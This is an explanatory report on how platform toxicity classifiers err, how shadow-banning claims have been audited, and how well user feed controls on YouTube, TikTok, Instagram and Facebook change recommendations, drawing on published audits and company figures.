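A classifier's mistakes depend heavily on what the platform uses it for. Jiménez-Durán ran Perspective, the software Nextdoor used, on about 200,000 random tweets, and 5.6% of them scored 0.8 or more for toxicity. Human annotators read 10,000 of the tweets, and a majority of annotators called only 0.56% hate speech. Toxicity is a broader category than hate, so the gap isn't an error rate. But if a platform used a 0.8 cut-off to demote hate speech, at least nine in ten of the demoted posts wouldn't be hate speech in the annotators' view. The software also misses hate in polite language. A short sentence denying the Holocaust scored 0.47, which would have passed Nextdoor's filter.

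Some of these mistakes affect the people the rules should protect. Jiménez-Durán first tried to sample tweets with slurs about race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but gave up because members of the targeted groups used most of those words themselves. Software that relies on such words would wrongly flag their tweets. In the 2021 survey, users from religious, sexual and racial minorities reported more harassment than other users, and more penalties from Twitter. The survey can't show whether the extra penalties came from biased software, malicious reports by other users or a difference in what people posted.

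Penalties on whole accounts affect harmless posts even when the platform correctly identifies the false ones. In the median Facebook group that Vincent and colleagues studied, about 90% of links went to sites that weren't rated as having low credibility. Facebook's penalty also reduced the reach of posts with those links. The penalty may be fair as a punishment, but the platform can't defend it as a judgement about each post.

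### Complaints of shadow banning

Authors who suspect a hidden penalty usually call it a shadow ban. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), drawing on work by Risius and Blasiak, divides shadow bans into four types. In a "ghost ban", only the author can see the post. A "search ban" removes it from search results, and a "search suggestion ban" removes it from the suggestions that appear as people type. "Downtiering" is down-ranking by the algorithm.

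The ways people usually check for a shadow ban detect some of these types better than others. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey in which 44% of the people who thought they had been shadow banned pointed to a drop in likes or other engagement, and 42% had checked their visibility from a second account. A second account can reveal a ghost ban or a search ban, but it can't reliably reveal down-ranking, because two people's feeds differ anyway. A drop in engagement could result from any type of shadow ban or from something else.

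Platforms have often denied shadow banning while also announcing that they reduce the reach of borderline posts. The dispute is partly about what "shadow banning" means. Telling authors about specific penalties is more useful than a denial, as Facebook did with its notices to groups and X now does with its file of labels.

Audits of Twitter found that shadow bans existed but were uncommon. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested 2.5 million profiles and, according to Jiménez-Durán, estimated that 2.3% of accounts had a shadow ban. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and fell mostly on accounts that behaved like bots. By contrast, 71% of the accounts in Jiménez-Durán's sample of hateful tweets already had a shadow ban when the experiment began. Twitter seems to have shadow-banned certain kinds of account heavily, which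 is consistent with most ordinary users never having a ban.

Critics often accuse TikTok of suppressing one side of a political dispute. Ibrahim and Girmay tested this in April 2026 by recording hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or US immigration enforcement. To compare large and small accounts, they divided each video's views by its author's number of followers.

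The researchers first analysed the data as many earlier audits had, treating every hourly reading as a separate observation. This gave a gap between the two sides that would arise by chance less than once in 10^140 times. But the typical video appeared in the data 99 times, so one unpopular video could count as 99 separate observations. When the researchers reduced each account to a single value, the gap disappeared. The side that had looked suppressed also had larger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic.

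The one robust difference the audit found was that videos critical of Trump or supportive of Palestinians got more likes, comments and shares per view than videos on the other side. This doesn't rule out suppression, but it shows that 67 accounts were enough to detect a sizeable effect.

The result doesn't rule out all suppression by TikTok. Too few of the videos were about immigration enforcement to test that topic, and the analysis could have missed a small penalty on the other two topics. It also compared whole accounts, so it couldn't detect the demotion of particular posts, which many creators complain about. A study of political accounts' total views might also miss a restriction on search. *Censorship Chokepoints* cites a report by Ryan and colleagues that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ+ hashtags in more than eight languages.

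An author whose views fall can therefore learn little from these audits about any one post. TikTok's own records could show whether the system offered the post to fewer people or the same number saw it and scrolled past, but the public view count doesn't distinguish between them.

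## What buttons, filters, topic settings and resets tell the system

Authors can do little about a penalty they can't see, but readers can change their own feeds with a growing set of controls. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, counted nine common types on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, Moy found that the available controls vary widely between platforms, and that outsiders know little about how platforms label content or how the controls change a feed. People therefore have to rely largely on the company's description to learn how a control works.

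| What the control acts on | Example | What the user can expect | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post | "Not interested" on Instagram or Facebook | Fewer similar posts, perhaps only for a while | The habits the system learns from |
| An account | Muting | No posts from that account | Similar posts from other accounts |
| A word | TikTok's keyword filters | No posts containing the word | Posts on the same subject that avoid the word |
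| A topic | TikTok's Manage Topics, Instagram's Your Algorithm | More or fewer posts on the topic | The platform's definition of the topic |
| A sensitive category | Instagram's "limit even more" setting | A stricter or looser limit | The classifier, and the platform's own rules |
| The history | Deleting watched videos, resetting the feed | Recommendations based on less evidence | Followed accounts and the person's habits |
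| The whole method | A chronological feed | A different rule for ordering posts | The platform's removals |

### Instructions and signals

Some controls are instructions with a defined effect. Muting a word on X, for example, filters out every matching post. Other controls, usually including "not interested" buttons, send a signal that the system weighs against everything else it has recorded about the person. Pressing the button provides some evidence about which posts the person will reject, but the system may have much more evidence pointing the other way.

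Netsafe's leaflet *Control your scroll* lists some of the other evidence TikTok learns from: a person's likes, comments, shares, searches and follows, how long they watch each video, whether they finish it, and what people with similar interests enjoy. A person might press "not interested" only once in an evening of watching 200 videos.

Facebook's engineers ran into this imbalance when they added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. They had billions of likes and other interactions to train on, but people pressed the new buttons far less often. Meta (2022) therefore trained a model to predict the preferences people would express, and combined its predictions with the thousands of signals Facebook already used. The buttons still provided new information because, as Meta noted, some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. A system that used only likes would get their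 preference backwards.

Platforms have good reason to treat some requests as signals rather than instructions. A person who presses "not interested" on a clip of a politician discussing hospital closures may be tired of the politician, the subject or the channel, or may have already seen the clip. The system can't determine which reason applies, so excluding all four would be a mistake. Treating the press as a signal also limits the effect of pressing the button by accident. Problems arise when a person thinks they have given an instruction but the platform treats it as a signal.

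### One post or one account

Meta promises little about what the "Not Interested" button does on Instagram's Explore page, which recommends posts from across the site. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system retrieves up to 1,500 posts, cuts them to 100 and then ranks those. If a person selects "Not Interested", the system "will attempt to filter out similar content in the future". Meta doesn't define "similar" or give a time limit. It also doesn't say whether the system filters at retrieval or in the final ranking, where a post might only drop a few places.

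The same document lists more than 30 predictions the system makes, most of them about whether the person will watch, like, save or share something. One is how likely the person is to press "Not Interested" on a post. This prediction depends partly on how often they have pressed it in the "recent past", so a press probably has less influence over time.

X's December 2026 weight on "not interested" was −55.72. If one press raised the predicted chance of another on similar posts from 0.5% to 2%, each of those posts would lose 0.84 points, more than the 0.708 that a certain like would add. If the press raised the chance only to 0.6%, each post would lose 0.056 points, which an 8-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like would offset. Even with a large negative weight, one press has a large effect only if the model learns a lot from it and applies that to the right posts.

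Facebook has since renamed its buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The old names described the effect better, because the change in ranking is only temporary and a person who reads "Not interested" has no reason to expect that. The effect is also temporary for Reels, the company's short videos, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today.

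Controls over accounts are usually firmer because the system can check which account posted something and doesn't have to guess what counts as similar. Muting an account on X works like muting a word, and YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" is a similarly specific request. Grover and Wang, two product managers at TikTok, explain that people there can use "not interested" to skip future videos from a particular creator or videos that use a particular sound. But muting one account for posting miracle cures doesn't affect other accounts that post them.

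### Words and topics

People who want to avoid a subject on TikTok can give the system an instruction through keyword filters or a signal through the Manage Topics sliders. TikTok says in *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) that the filters "will restrict content containing any keyword" users add, while the sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely" but can change how often topics appear.

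A keyword filter matches words rather than what the person means by them. Somebody who filters "cancer" because of a relative's illness will also lose horoscopes for the star sign, and will still see a video about chemotherapy that never uses the word. TikTok's "smart" filters, introduced in June 2025, use AI to add related words. If a person filters "remodeling", the app may add "renovations", and it may also catch alternate spellings such as "c@t" for "cat", according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control*. This should let fewer unwanted videos through, but also hide more that the person would have liked.

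The app shows people which words it has added, so they can at least spot the wrong ones. TikTok also promised to let them accept or reject individual words and to raise the limit to 200 keywords. It reported that people had entered more than 200 million words to filter, but that figure doesn't measure how many unwanted videos the filters stopped.

Manage Topics has sliders for more than ten broad subjects, such as sports, travel and dance. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch overview, explains that people can tap a button to see what a topic covers. "Creative arts", for example, includes painting, graphic design and art tutorials. Because the topics are so broad, a football fan who is tired of golf can't turn it down without turning down all sports, unless they filter the word "golf".

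Instagram's Your Algorithm lets people make narrower requests. It shows them an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations, and they can add topics or ask for more or less of each. It launched for Reels in the United States in December 2025 (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). Instagram extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and it is now available worldwide in English. A change in one place applies to all three. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", with the interest that led to the recommendation.

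Showing people the list is useful because they can't correct a guess they don't know about. But the list contains only topics, and Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026) found in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the company's later experiments also didn't address some of users' biggest requests. Those experiments mostly make the panel easier to reach, for instance by letting people drag down the home screen to open it. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, warned that some of them "might not work".

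Facebook has its own version of Your Algorithm, which also starts with a list of interests inferred from a person's activity. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. This makes sense for a subject the person has never clicked on, because posts about it might otherwise never rank high enough to test whether the person likes them.

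It also means that behaviour probably decides what the feed shows later. In the hypothetical feed of five posts, a request for more history put the lecture first at a weight of 0.6 and changed nothing at 0.1. If Facebook let the weight fall from 0.6 to 0.1, the lecture would go back to the bottom unless the person had watched enough lectures in the meantime to raise its base score. A temporary boost therefore works well for someone discovering a new hobby, but badly for someone who wants to watch more lectures and keeps choosing football. The second person most needs a control that doesn't depend on their clicks.

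### Sensitive categories

With a personal moderation setting, the platform's classifier still scores each post for a category such as graphic violence, but the user chooses how cautious to be.

The cut-off formula for platforms, h / (h + b), also works for one person if b is the benefit of hiding a graphic post and h is the harm of hiding a harmless one. People who weigh these differently might choose different cut-offs. For a user who finds seeing a graphic post four times as bad as missing a harmless one, the best cut-off is 1/5, or 0.2. For a user who follows war reporting and has the opposite priorities, it is 4/5, or 0.8. A post that scores 0.6 should be hidden from the first user and shown to the second, so a platform with one cut-off for everybody will make the wrong choice for at least one of them.

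Each user can choose how much risk to accept, but neither can change the score or what counts as violence. If the classifier mistakes a surgical training video for violence and gives it 0.9, it is hidden from both users. If the platform removes everything that scores 0.95 or more, the second user can't choose to see that content.

Platforms rarely let users choose a numerical setting. Instagram's 2021 setting had three levels, and TikTok's Restricted Mode is an on/off switch that further limits content that may not be "comfortable" for a broad audience. A user who chooses Instagram's "limit even more" can't tell how many harmless posts they will miss.

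TikTok's Manage Topics settings include a slider for AI-generated videos. A TikTok statement quoted by Social Media Today describes it as a way to adjust the mix of a feed "rather than removing or replacing content". The user chooses how often AI videos appear, while TikTok decides which videos count as AI-generated and how sure it has to be to label them that way.

The slider can only affect videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* notes that creators sometimes forget to label AI videos, and that labels can disappear when someone downloads and reuploads a video. Suppose 100 AI videos would have reached a person's feed, and TikTok recognises 70 of them. If the lowest setting cuts those 70 by 80%, 14 remain, along with the 30 that TikTok missed, so the person would see 44 AI videos, a reduction of 56%.

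Sometimes another person or the platform makes the choice. In November 2026, Pinterest began letting parents limit AI-generated content in their teenagers' recommendations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*). TikTok itself keeps videos with mature themes from teenagers. Grover and Wang say that it made more than 65,000 videos about cosmetic surgery ineligible for teenagers' feeds in two months. Neither is a user control in the strict sense, because the person reading the feed didn't choose it.

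### Histories and resets

Other controls remove evidence about a user's interests instead of adding to it. TikTok lets people delete some or all of the videos in their watch history, and Search Engine Journal reported in 2023 that the system then stops using those videos for future recommendations. This helps someone who knows what skewed their recommendations, such as a child borrowing the phone for a week. But the person has to find the videos, and any likes, searches or follows from that week are separate evidence.

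A full reset is simpler but much less precise. TikTok introduced one in 2023, which Grover and Wang say makes a user's feed look "as if they just signed up for TikTok". The reset keeps the user's filters, other settings and followed accounts. Dave's Computer Tips' *How to Refresh TikTok For You Feed* reproduces the confirmation screens, where TikTok warns users that the feed will start with popular videos, that it will become more personal as they use it, and that they can't undo the refresh. TikTok promises them new recommendations, which doesn't necessarily mean it will erase its records.

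Even after a reset, the feed reflects the platform's choices, because it starts with videos that are popular with other people. The person's habits also stay the same, so someone who wants to get away from diet videos but can't help watching them will soon give the system the same evidence again. A reset discards good guesses along with bad ones, so a person who wants to remove one interest from the feed has to rebuild all the others from the beginning. Keyword filters survive the reset and can still keep out at least some videos on an unwanted subject.

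### A different method of ranking

Some platforms let people leave the personalised feed altogether. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the person follows. A non-personalised feed may still use an algorithm, as Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* points out, so long as it doesn't use the person's likes, location or history. For instance, it could rank posts by their total likes from all users.

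Choosing a chronological feed or one ranked by total likes is a clear instruction, and it stops the person's later clicks from changing the order. But it gives them no say over particular subjects. In a feed ranked by total likes, political outrage could easily stay at the top. In a chronological feed, an account that posts 40 times a day takes up 40 times as much space as one that posts once. The person can unfollow the busy account, but can't ask for a quarter of its posts. Posts that the platform has removed don't appear in either feed.

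### How long a rejection should last

In the opinion piece *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Christoph Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, argues that platforms should say more clearly what a person's request will do. Trattner imagines someone whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the person reads everything about it and watches videos about treatments. The results are reassuring and the person loses interest, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. The system recorded what they watched, but not whether they watched from enjoyment, fear or a wish to check a claim.

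Suppose the person now rejects these videos, and the system treats the rejection as a signal rather than an instruction to stop showing them. The numbers here are invented. The system estimates the person's interest at 0.8 and recommends videos on any subject that scores above 0.4. The rejection lowers the score by 0.5, to 0.3, so the videos stop. Ten days later, the person reads one article about the illness, which adds 0.2. The score rises to 0.5 and the videos come back, even though the person never withdrew the request.

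The videos could also return without the article. If the deduction is temporary and has shrunk to 0.25, while the system's estimate of the person's interest has stayed at 0.8, the score is 0.55. An instruction, such as a month's pause on the subject, would have prevented both outcomes, because a filter would keep the videos out for that month whatever their score.

Trattner thinks any such request needs a clear scope and duration. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a person should know which one they are making. The scope might be a source, a subject or a style of coverage. Someone might want to keep seeing a local newspaper but get fewer unsolicited disaster videos, and they should still be able to find the newspaper's disaster coverage through search.

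Persistence is how long a request keeps its effect when the user's later behaviour conflicts with it. It differs from duration because a platform could offer a month's pause and still cancel it after one click. Trattner's first proposal would prevent this by making an explicit pause or removal last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. The second would let people suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest, which a full reset can't do. The third would have platforms explain what they will show instead, such as posts from followed accounts, selected topics or whatever is generally popular.

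Current controls vary in how clearly they define their scope and duration. TikTok's keyword filters have a clear scope, and TikTok warns users that its topic sliders don't exclude anything. Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, but none of these is long enough for someone who wants a month's pause. "Not interested" on Instagram's Explore page has no clear scope or stated duration.

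Someone who tells the system to exclude content about an illness may later develop it, and nothing in the feed will remind them that a lasting filter is hiding useful information. A fixed end date or an occasional reminder of active filters would solve much of this problem. Trattner would also let "show less" remain adaptive, provided people understand what it means. That seems right, because many people who press a button on one dull video don't want to decide what they will see for the next year.

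A harder problem is that platforms can't identify every post on a subject. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect, and suggests that platforms show people how they have interpreted a request and let them correct it. A platform therefore can't guarantee that no video about the illness will appear during the pause, but it can guarantee that reading an article won't end the pause, since that depends only on its own rules. Auditors could test this by having two groups of accounts exclude a subject, having only one group read an article about it, and checking whether recommendations on the subject return sooner for that group.

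## Whether existing controls change what people see

Platforms often promise "fewer" posts of some kind without stating how many fewer. Outside researchers can measure the change by recording what real users see, or by running automated accounts (sock puppets) that follow a script to watch and click. The two main studies of YouTube's buttons, both based on 2022 data, each used a different one of these methods and got very different results.

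### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that 22,722 people took part. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video, and Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of it. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the version: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or the removal of the video from the person's watch history. For a control group, the button sent nothing.

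Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended to that person afterwards, and counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. For example, one volunteer rejected a list of horror films with frightening twist endings and later got a list of the scariest opening scenes. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and Mozilla used their judgements to train a model to estimate whether the remaining pairs were too similar.

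In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad. All four signals lowered the rate, but "dislike" and "not interested" lowered it only slightly. "Don't recommend channel" and removal from the watch history worked better, yet even the best signal prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations.

The 2.3% sounds small because it is a share of pairs, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation. Someone who rejects 10 videos and then gets 100 recommendations has 1,000 pairs. If 23 of those are bad, up to 23 of the 100 recommendations could resemble something the person rejected.

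Mozilla also checked whether the "don't recommend channel" button stopped recommendations from the rejected channel. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. The button cut this to about 0.1%, a large reduction, but a simple filter could have cut it to zero. Some volunteers may have given YouTube a reason to ignore the request, for instance by searching for one of the channel's videos and watching it, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

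Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 automated accounts instead of volunteers, and 139 of them ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then tried one method of removing the topic from its recommendations, repeating it 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video before and after each stage.

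After the viewing stage, the assigned topic filled between 20% and 37% of the homepage, depending on the topic. The attempts to remove it had these results:

| What the account did 40 times | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage | Topics with a significant reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Deleted a watched video from the history | −77% | 3 of 4 |
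| Pressed "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Disliked a video it had watched | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watched politically neutral news | −38% | 2 of 4 |
| Opened a recommended video and disliked it | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Only refreshed the page | +32% | 0 of 4 |

Each combination of topic and action had five accounts, so each percentage for a single topic comes from about 50 recommendations. The order of the middle rows could easily change in a larger study, but the gap between "Not interested" and doing nothing is too wide to dismiss.

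"Don't recommend channel" worked roughly as labeled. At the end, no more than 2% of recommendations came from channels the account had rejected, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. "Not interested" also removed most videos from channels the account had never rejected, so YouTube must have applied it to something broader than a channel.

None of these actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. But the researchers always measured these recommendations while playing the same video, which was about the topic they were trying to remove. Liu and colleagues think the video that is playing probably influences the sidebar more than the account's earlier activity does. Mozilla found that the signals it tested had less effect in the sidebar than on the homepage. People who want to get rid of a topic therefore can't expect the buttons to help much while they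 are still watching videos about it.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree about how well the buttons work and which one works best. Mozilla found the "not interested" button nearly useless, while Liu and colleagues found it the most effective.

One reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured whether the homepage showed less of a whole topic, while Mozilla measured whether later videos anywhere on the site resembled one particular video. Somebody might reject a horror list because they had already seen it or disliked the presenter, and still want other horror lists. Mozilla would count those other lists as bad recommendations even though the person didn't object to them.

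The number of presses probably matters more. Mozilla's volunteers gave about 80 pieces of feedback for every 1,000 videos they watched. The automated accounts watched 40 videos, then had 40 opportunities to reject the same topic and pressed the button whenever a video on it appeared. The reason for a single press is unclear, but it becomes fairly obvious after dozens of presses on clips that share only a subject. "Don't recommend channel" doesn't need this repetition because the first press identifies the channel, which may be why it did better among Mozilla's volunteers.

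YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button was also the most effective control Mozilla tested when it looked only at recommendations from other channels, so the button's effect can't come only from blocking the chosen channel. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may treat the button as strong negative feedback in general, or that people who see less of a channel click on fewer similar videos.

The volunteers also kept using YouTube, so they could reject a video and later watch similar ones, whereas the accounts that pressed "Not interested" watched nothing during that stage. Volunteers, including those in Mozilla's control group, could still use YouTube's own buttons. This would have reduced bad recommendations in the control group and made the extension's signals look weaker than they were.

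Liu and colleagues therefore show what the button can do for someone who presses it very persistently and stops watching the topic. Mozilla's result is a better guide to what most people get from pressing it now and then, though its volunteers probably press such buttons more than most people, since they cared enough about their recommendations to install an extension.

Responding to Mozilla's study, a YouTube spokesperson told The Verge, as quoted by 9to5Google, that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla hadn't taken into account how YouTube's systems actually work. The first point fairly answers the complaint that similar videos kept appearing, since YouTube never promised to remove them all, but it doesn't explain why some videos from a rejected channel still got through. It also fits poorly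 with Liu and colleagues' results, in which "Not interested" came close to filtering out a whole viewpoint for three of the four topics.

### TikTok, and what happens when the rejections stop

A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether rejecting a topic still has an effect after a person stops repeating the rejection and watches the topic. The researchers ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app, which most people use but earlier audits had mostly avoided. They also copied an account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could treat the copies differently and compare the results from the same starting point.

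The experiment began with accounts set up to simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. A cooking account played 25 videos from a search and then every relevant video in its feed. Cooking then appeared in 44.5% of its next 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of what accounts saw if they kept watching them, 16% if they skipped them, and 4.75% if they marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The accounts that used "Not Interested" watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so pressing the button after every view evidently outweighed the viewing.

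The researchers then ran the full experiment 15 times, five for each topic. Pressing "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

After 200 videos, half of the accounts stopped rejecting the topic and watched it instead. The researchers counted a "relapse" if one of these accounts then saw significantly more of the topic than its copy, which had kept rejecting it.

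| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Rejecting a topic with the button therefore had a more lasting effect than skipping its videos. But on TikTok, a third of the accounts that stopped using the button after 200 videos and then watched the topic lost at least some of that effect. This bears on Trattner's question about instructions that conflict with later behaviour.

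This comparison isn't quite right for measuring persistence. In the button runs, the accounts that stopped pressing the button and the copies that kept pressing it both watched videos on the topic, so they differed only in the presses. A relapse therefore shows the effect of no longer pressing the button, but not whether the topic would have come back if the account had also stopped watching it. A third copy that skipped the topic could have tested that. A relapse also isn't necessarily a failure by TikTok, because a person who starts watching cooking videos again may want them back, though someone trying to avoid gambling videos would probably consider it a failure.

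Kaplan and colleagues warn that people may not get the same results. Their accounts each had one interest and rejected it every time. They never liked a video, followed a creator, or developed a new interest to replace the old one. People who complain that "Not Interested" does nothing may also be right about their own feeds. A statistically significant reduction can still be much smaller than they expected.

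Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of what personalises the "For You" page and found that this had changed significantly in three years. This is another reason not to treat the YouTube results from 2022 as a description of YouTube today. The data TikTok held on the test accounts also suggested that it may not always have counted explicit actions such as likes and follows. An audit can therefore underestimate a control's effect if the platform ignores the actions of the automated account using it.

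### Meta's own measurements

Meta can see how its recommender responds to a request, while outside auditors have to infer it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm, where people can add or remove interests. Its writers all work for Meta, so these are the company's figures for its own product.

Among people who added interests on Instagram and then watched more than ten videos, the average user saw at least one matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. One video a day is a weak test, and some matches would have appeared anyway. To find out how many, the engineers removed the parts of the system that respond to requests, one after another, for randomly chosen users. Removing all of these parts lowered the share of new interests with a same-day match by 33.5 percentage points. Subtracting that drop from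 79.6% suggests that about 46% of new interests would have had a match anyway, although the 79.6% and 33.5-point figures use slightly different definitions.

The largest part of the effect, 13.7 points, came from retrieving extra candidates for the requested interest. Reserving a few top positions for matching videos contributed 11.1 points, and raising those videos' ranking scores contributed 8.7. These shares depend partly on the order in which the engineers removed the parts, but they support the idea that a control works better if it can add new posts to the candidate pool as well as reorder those already there.

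Requests also continued to affect recommendations for most users. Among eligible people who had declared an interest, 82.6% got at least 5% of their recommendations from their declared interests. A separate model that analyzed the videos classified 87.2% of a sample as being on the right topic.

Guo and colleagues report much less about removing an interest. They tested a stronger penalty, which also demoted ordinary recommendations that resembled the unwanted interest. The share of unwanted interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day, and 24% lower after four weeks, than with Instagram's existing filter. But they don't give the share itself, so readers can't tell whether the control is good or poor. On the first day, the share could have fallen from 50% to about 44%, or from 5% to about 4.4%.

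Instagram stores a user's requests separately from the interests it infers, so later viewing can't delete a request. The boost to a new interest's ranking score is temporary, but Instagram also tracks how often each requested interest has appeared and looks for more videos when one has become scarce. Someone who asks for more history videos but keeps clicking on football is therefore more likely to keep seeing some history than the temporary boost alone would suggest.

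People had mixed reactions to the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of the others, but they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent about 10% less time on each. A recommender that learned only from viewing time would therefore rank the requested videos lower.

In a second Meta experiment, on feedback buttons, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026, *Shape Your Feed*) used a language model to suggest specific reasons for rejecting a post, such as its subject or style, instead of fixed options like "spam". When people saw both kinds together, they chose the specific reasons 76% of the time. The researchers then tested the new options for several months on adults in the United States and Canada, with and without a system that changed the feed in response to their choices.

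| Change compared with the existing feed | New options only | New options and a system that acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on feedback options | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |

In the experiment, better feedback options alone led people to report more of what they didn't want, but the feed didn't improve until the system also removed and reordered posts. How often people use a control therefore may not show whether it works. The improvements are averages that include people who never gave feedback, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

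### Who knows about the buttons and uses them

A control can't help people who don't know about it. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, excluded anyone who failed attention checks, and weighted the remaining answers by age and gender. They asked who had heard of each control, who had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and how effective users thought it was, from 1 to 5.

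| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it, among those who knew of it and had had unwanted recommendations | Average rating by those users | Reduction on the homepage in the automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 | 88% |
| Deleting from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 | 45% or 30% |

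About 44% of people didn't know that "Not interested" existed, although it had worked best in the test. The best-known control, "dislike", was among the weakest. People seemed to realise this, since few used it to change their recommendations. If the rates for each control apply to all adult users, just under half had ever pressed "Not interested" to change their recommendations, and under a third had pressed "Don't recommend channel" to do so.

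The survey included only adults. In a 2026 review about teenagers, described by the Annenberg School for Communication, Moy examined which controls five platforms offer, but not how many teenagers use them. Moy calls the available controls quite limited.

Part of the problem is that companies put the controls where they are hard to find. On YouTube, "Not interested" was in a three-dot menu, and users who wanted to delete a video from their history had to find it on the history page. To reach TikTok's "Not Interested" button, users had to long-press the video or open the "Share" menu, where most people would be unlikely to look for it.

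Mozilla tested how much its one-click button increased feedback by hiding it from an extra group of volunteers, who had only YouTube's own controls. They gave about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 80 among people who had the button. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla left out everyone with more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates were 23 and 50, and the difference was significant. In both analyses, people with the button gave roughly twice as much feedback. The button had no significant effect on how many videos people watched, so YouTube couldn't easily argue that it would drive viewers away.

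Doubling the feedback wouldn't double the benefit if YouTube still gave each button press little weight, and Xu and colleagues' result suggests that it might not help at all. But a recommender that did use the presses would have more evidence, and in particular more chances to learn what several rejected videos had in common.

### Feeling in control

People's ratings of the YouTube buttons don't match the automated test results very well. They rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, but "Not interested" did best in the automated test. One likely reason is that people can more easily check whether "Don't recommend channel" worked, by seeing whether the channel has disappeared. To judge "Not interested", they would have to remember how many similar videos they used to see and estimate how many they would have seen without pressing it.

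Mozilla's figures show how hard it is for one person to tell whether a control works. Suppose a control halves the rate of bad recommendations, meaning those similar to a video the person rejected, from 2.3% to 1.15%. The person would need to count around 2,000 recommendations with the control and another 2,000 without it to have a good chance of telling the difference from luck. Bad recommendations also became rarer over time in Mozilla's data, whether or not a button had helped, so someone who pressed a useless button could easily see the decline and conclude that the button worked.

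For *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues built an experimental social media feed with settings that either worked or acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not they worked, so a platform could improve its satisfaction scores by adding settings that don't work. When the feed didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves.

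Satisfaction is still useful evidence, but a study needs something else alongside it. In *Putting Users in Control of their Recommendations*, Harper and colleagues (2015) let people adjust how popular and how recent their recommended films were. People rated the resulting lists much more highly. Some of that could be a placebo effect, but these sliders did change the list, and different people chose different settings. If their choices reflected their tastes, no single default would have suited them all.

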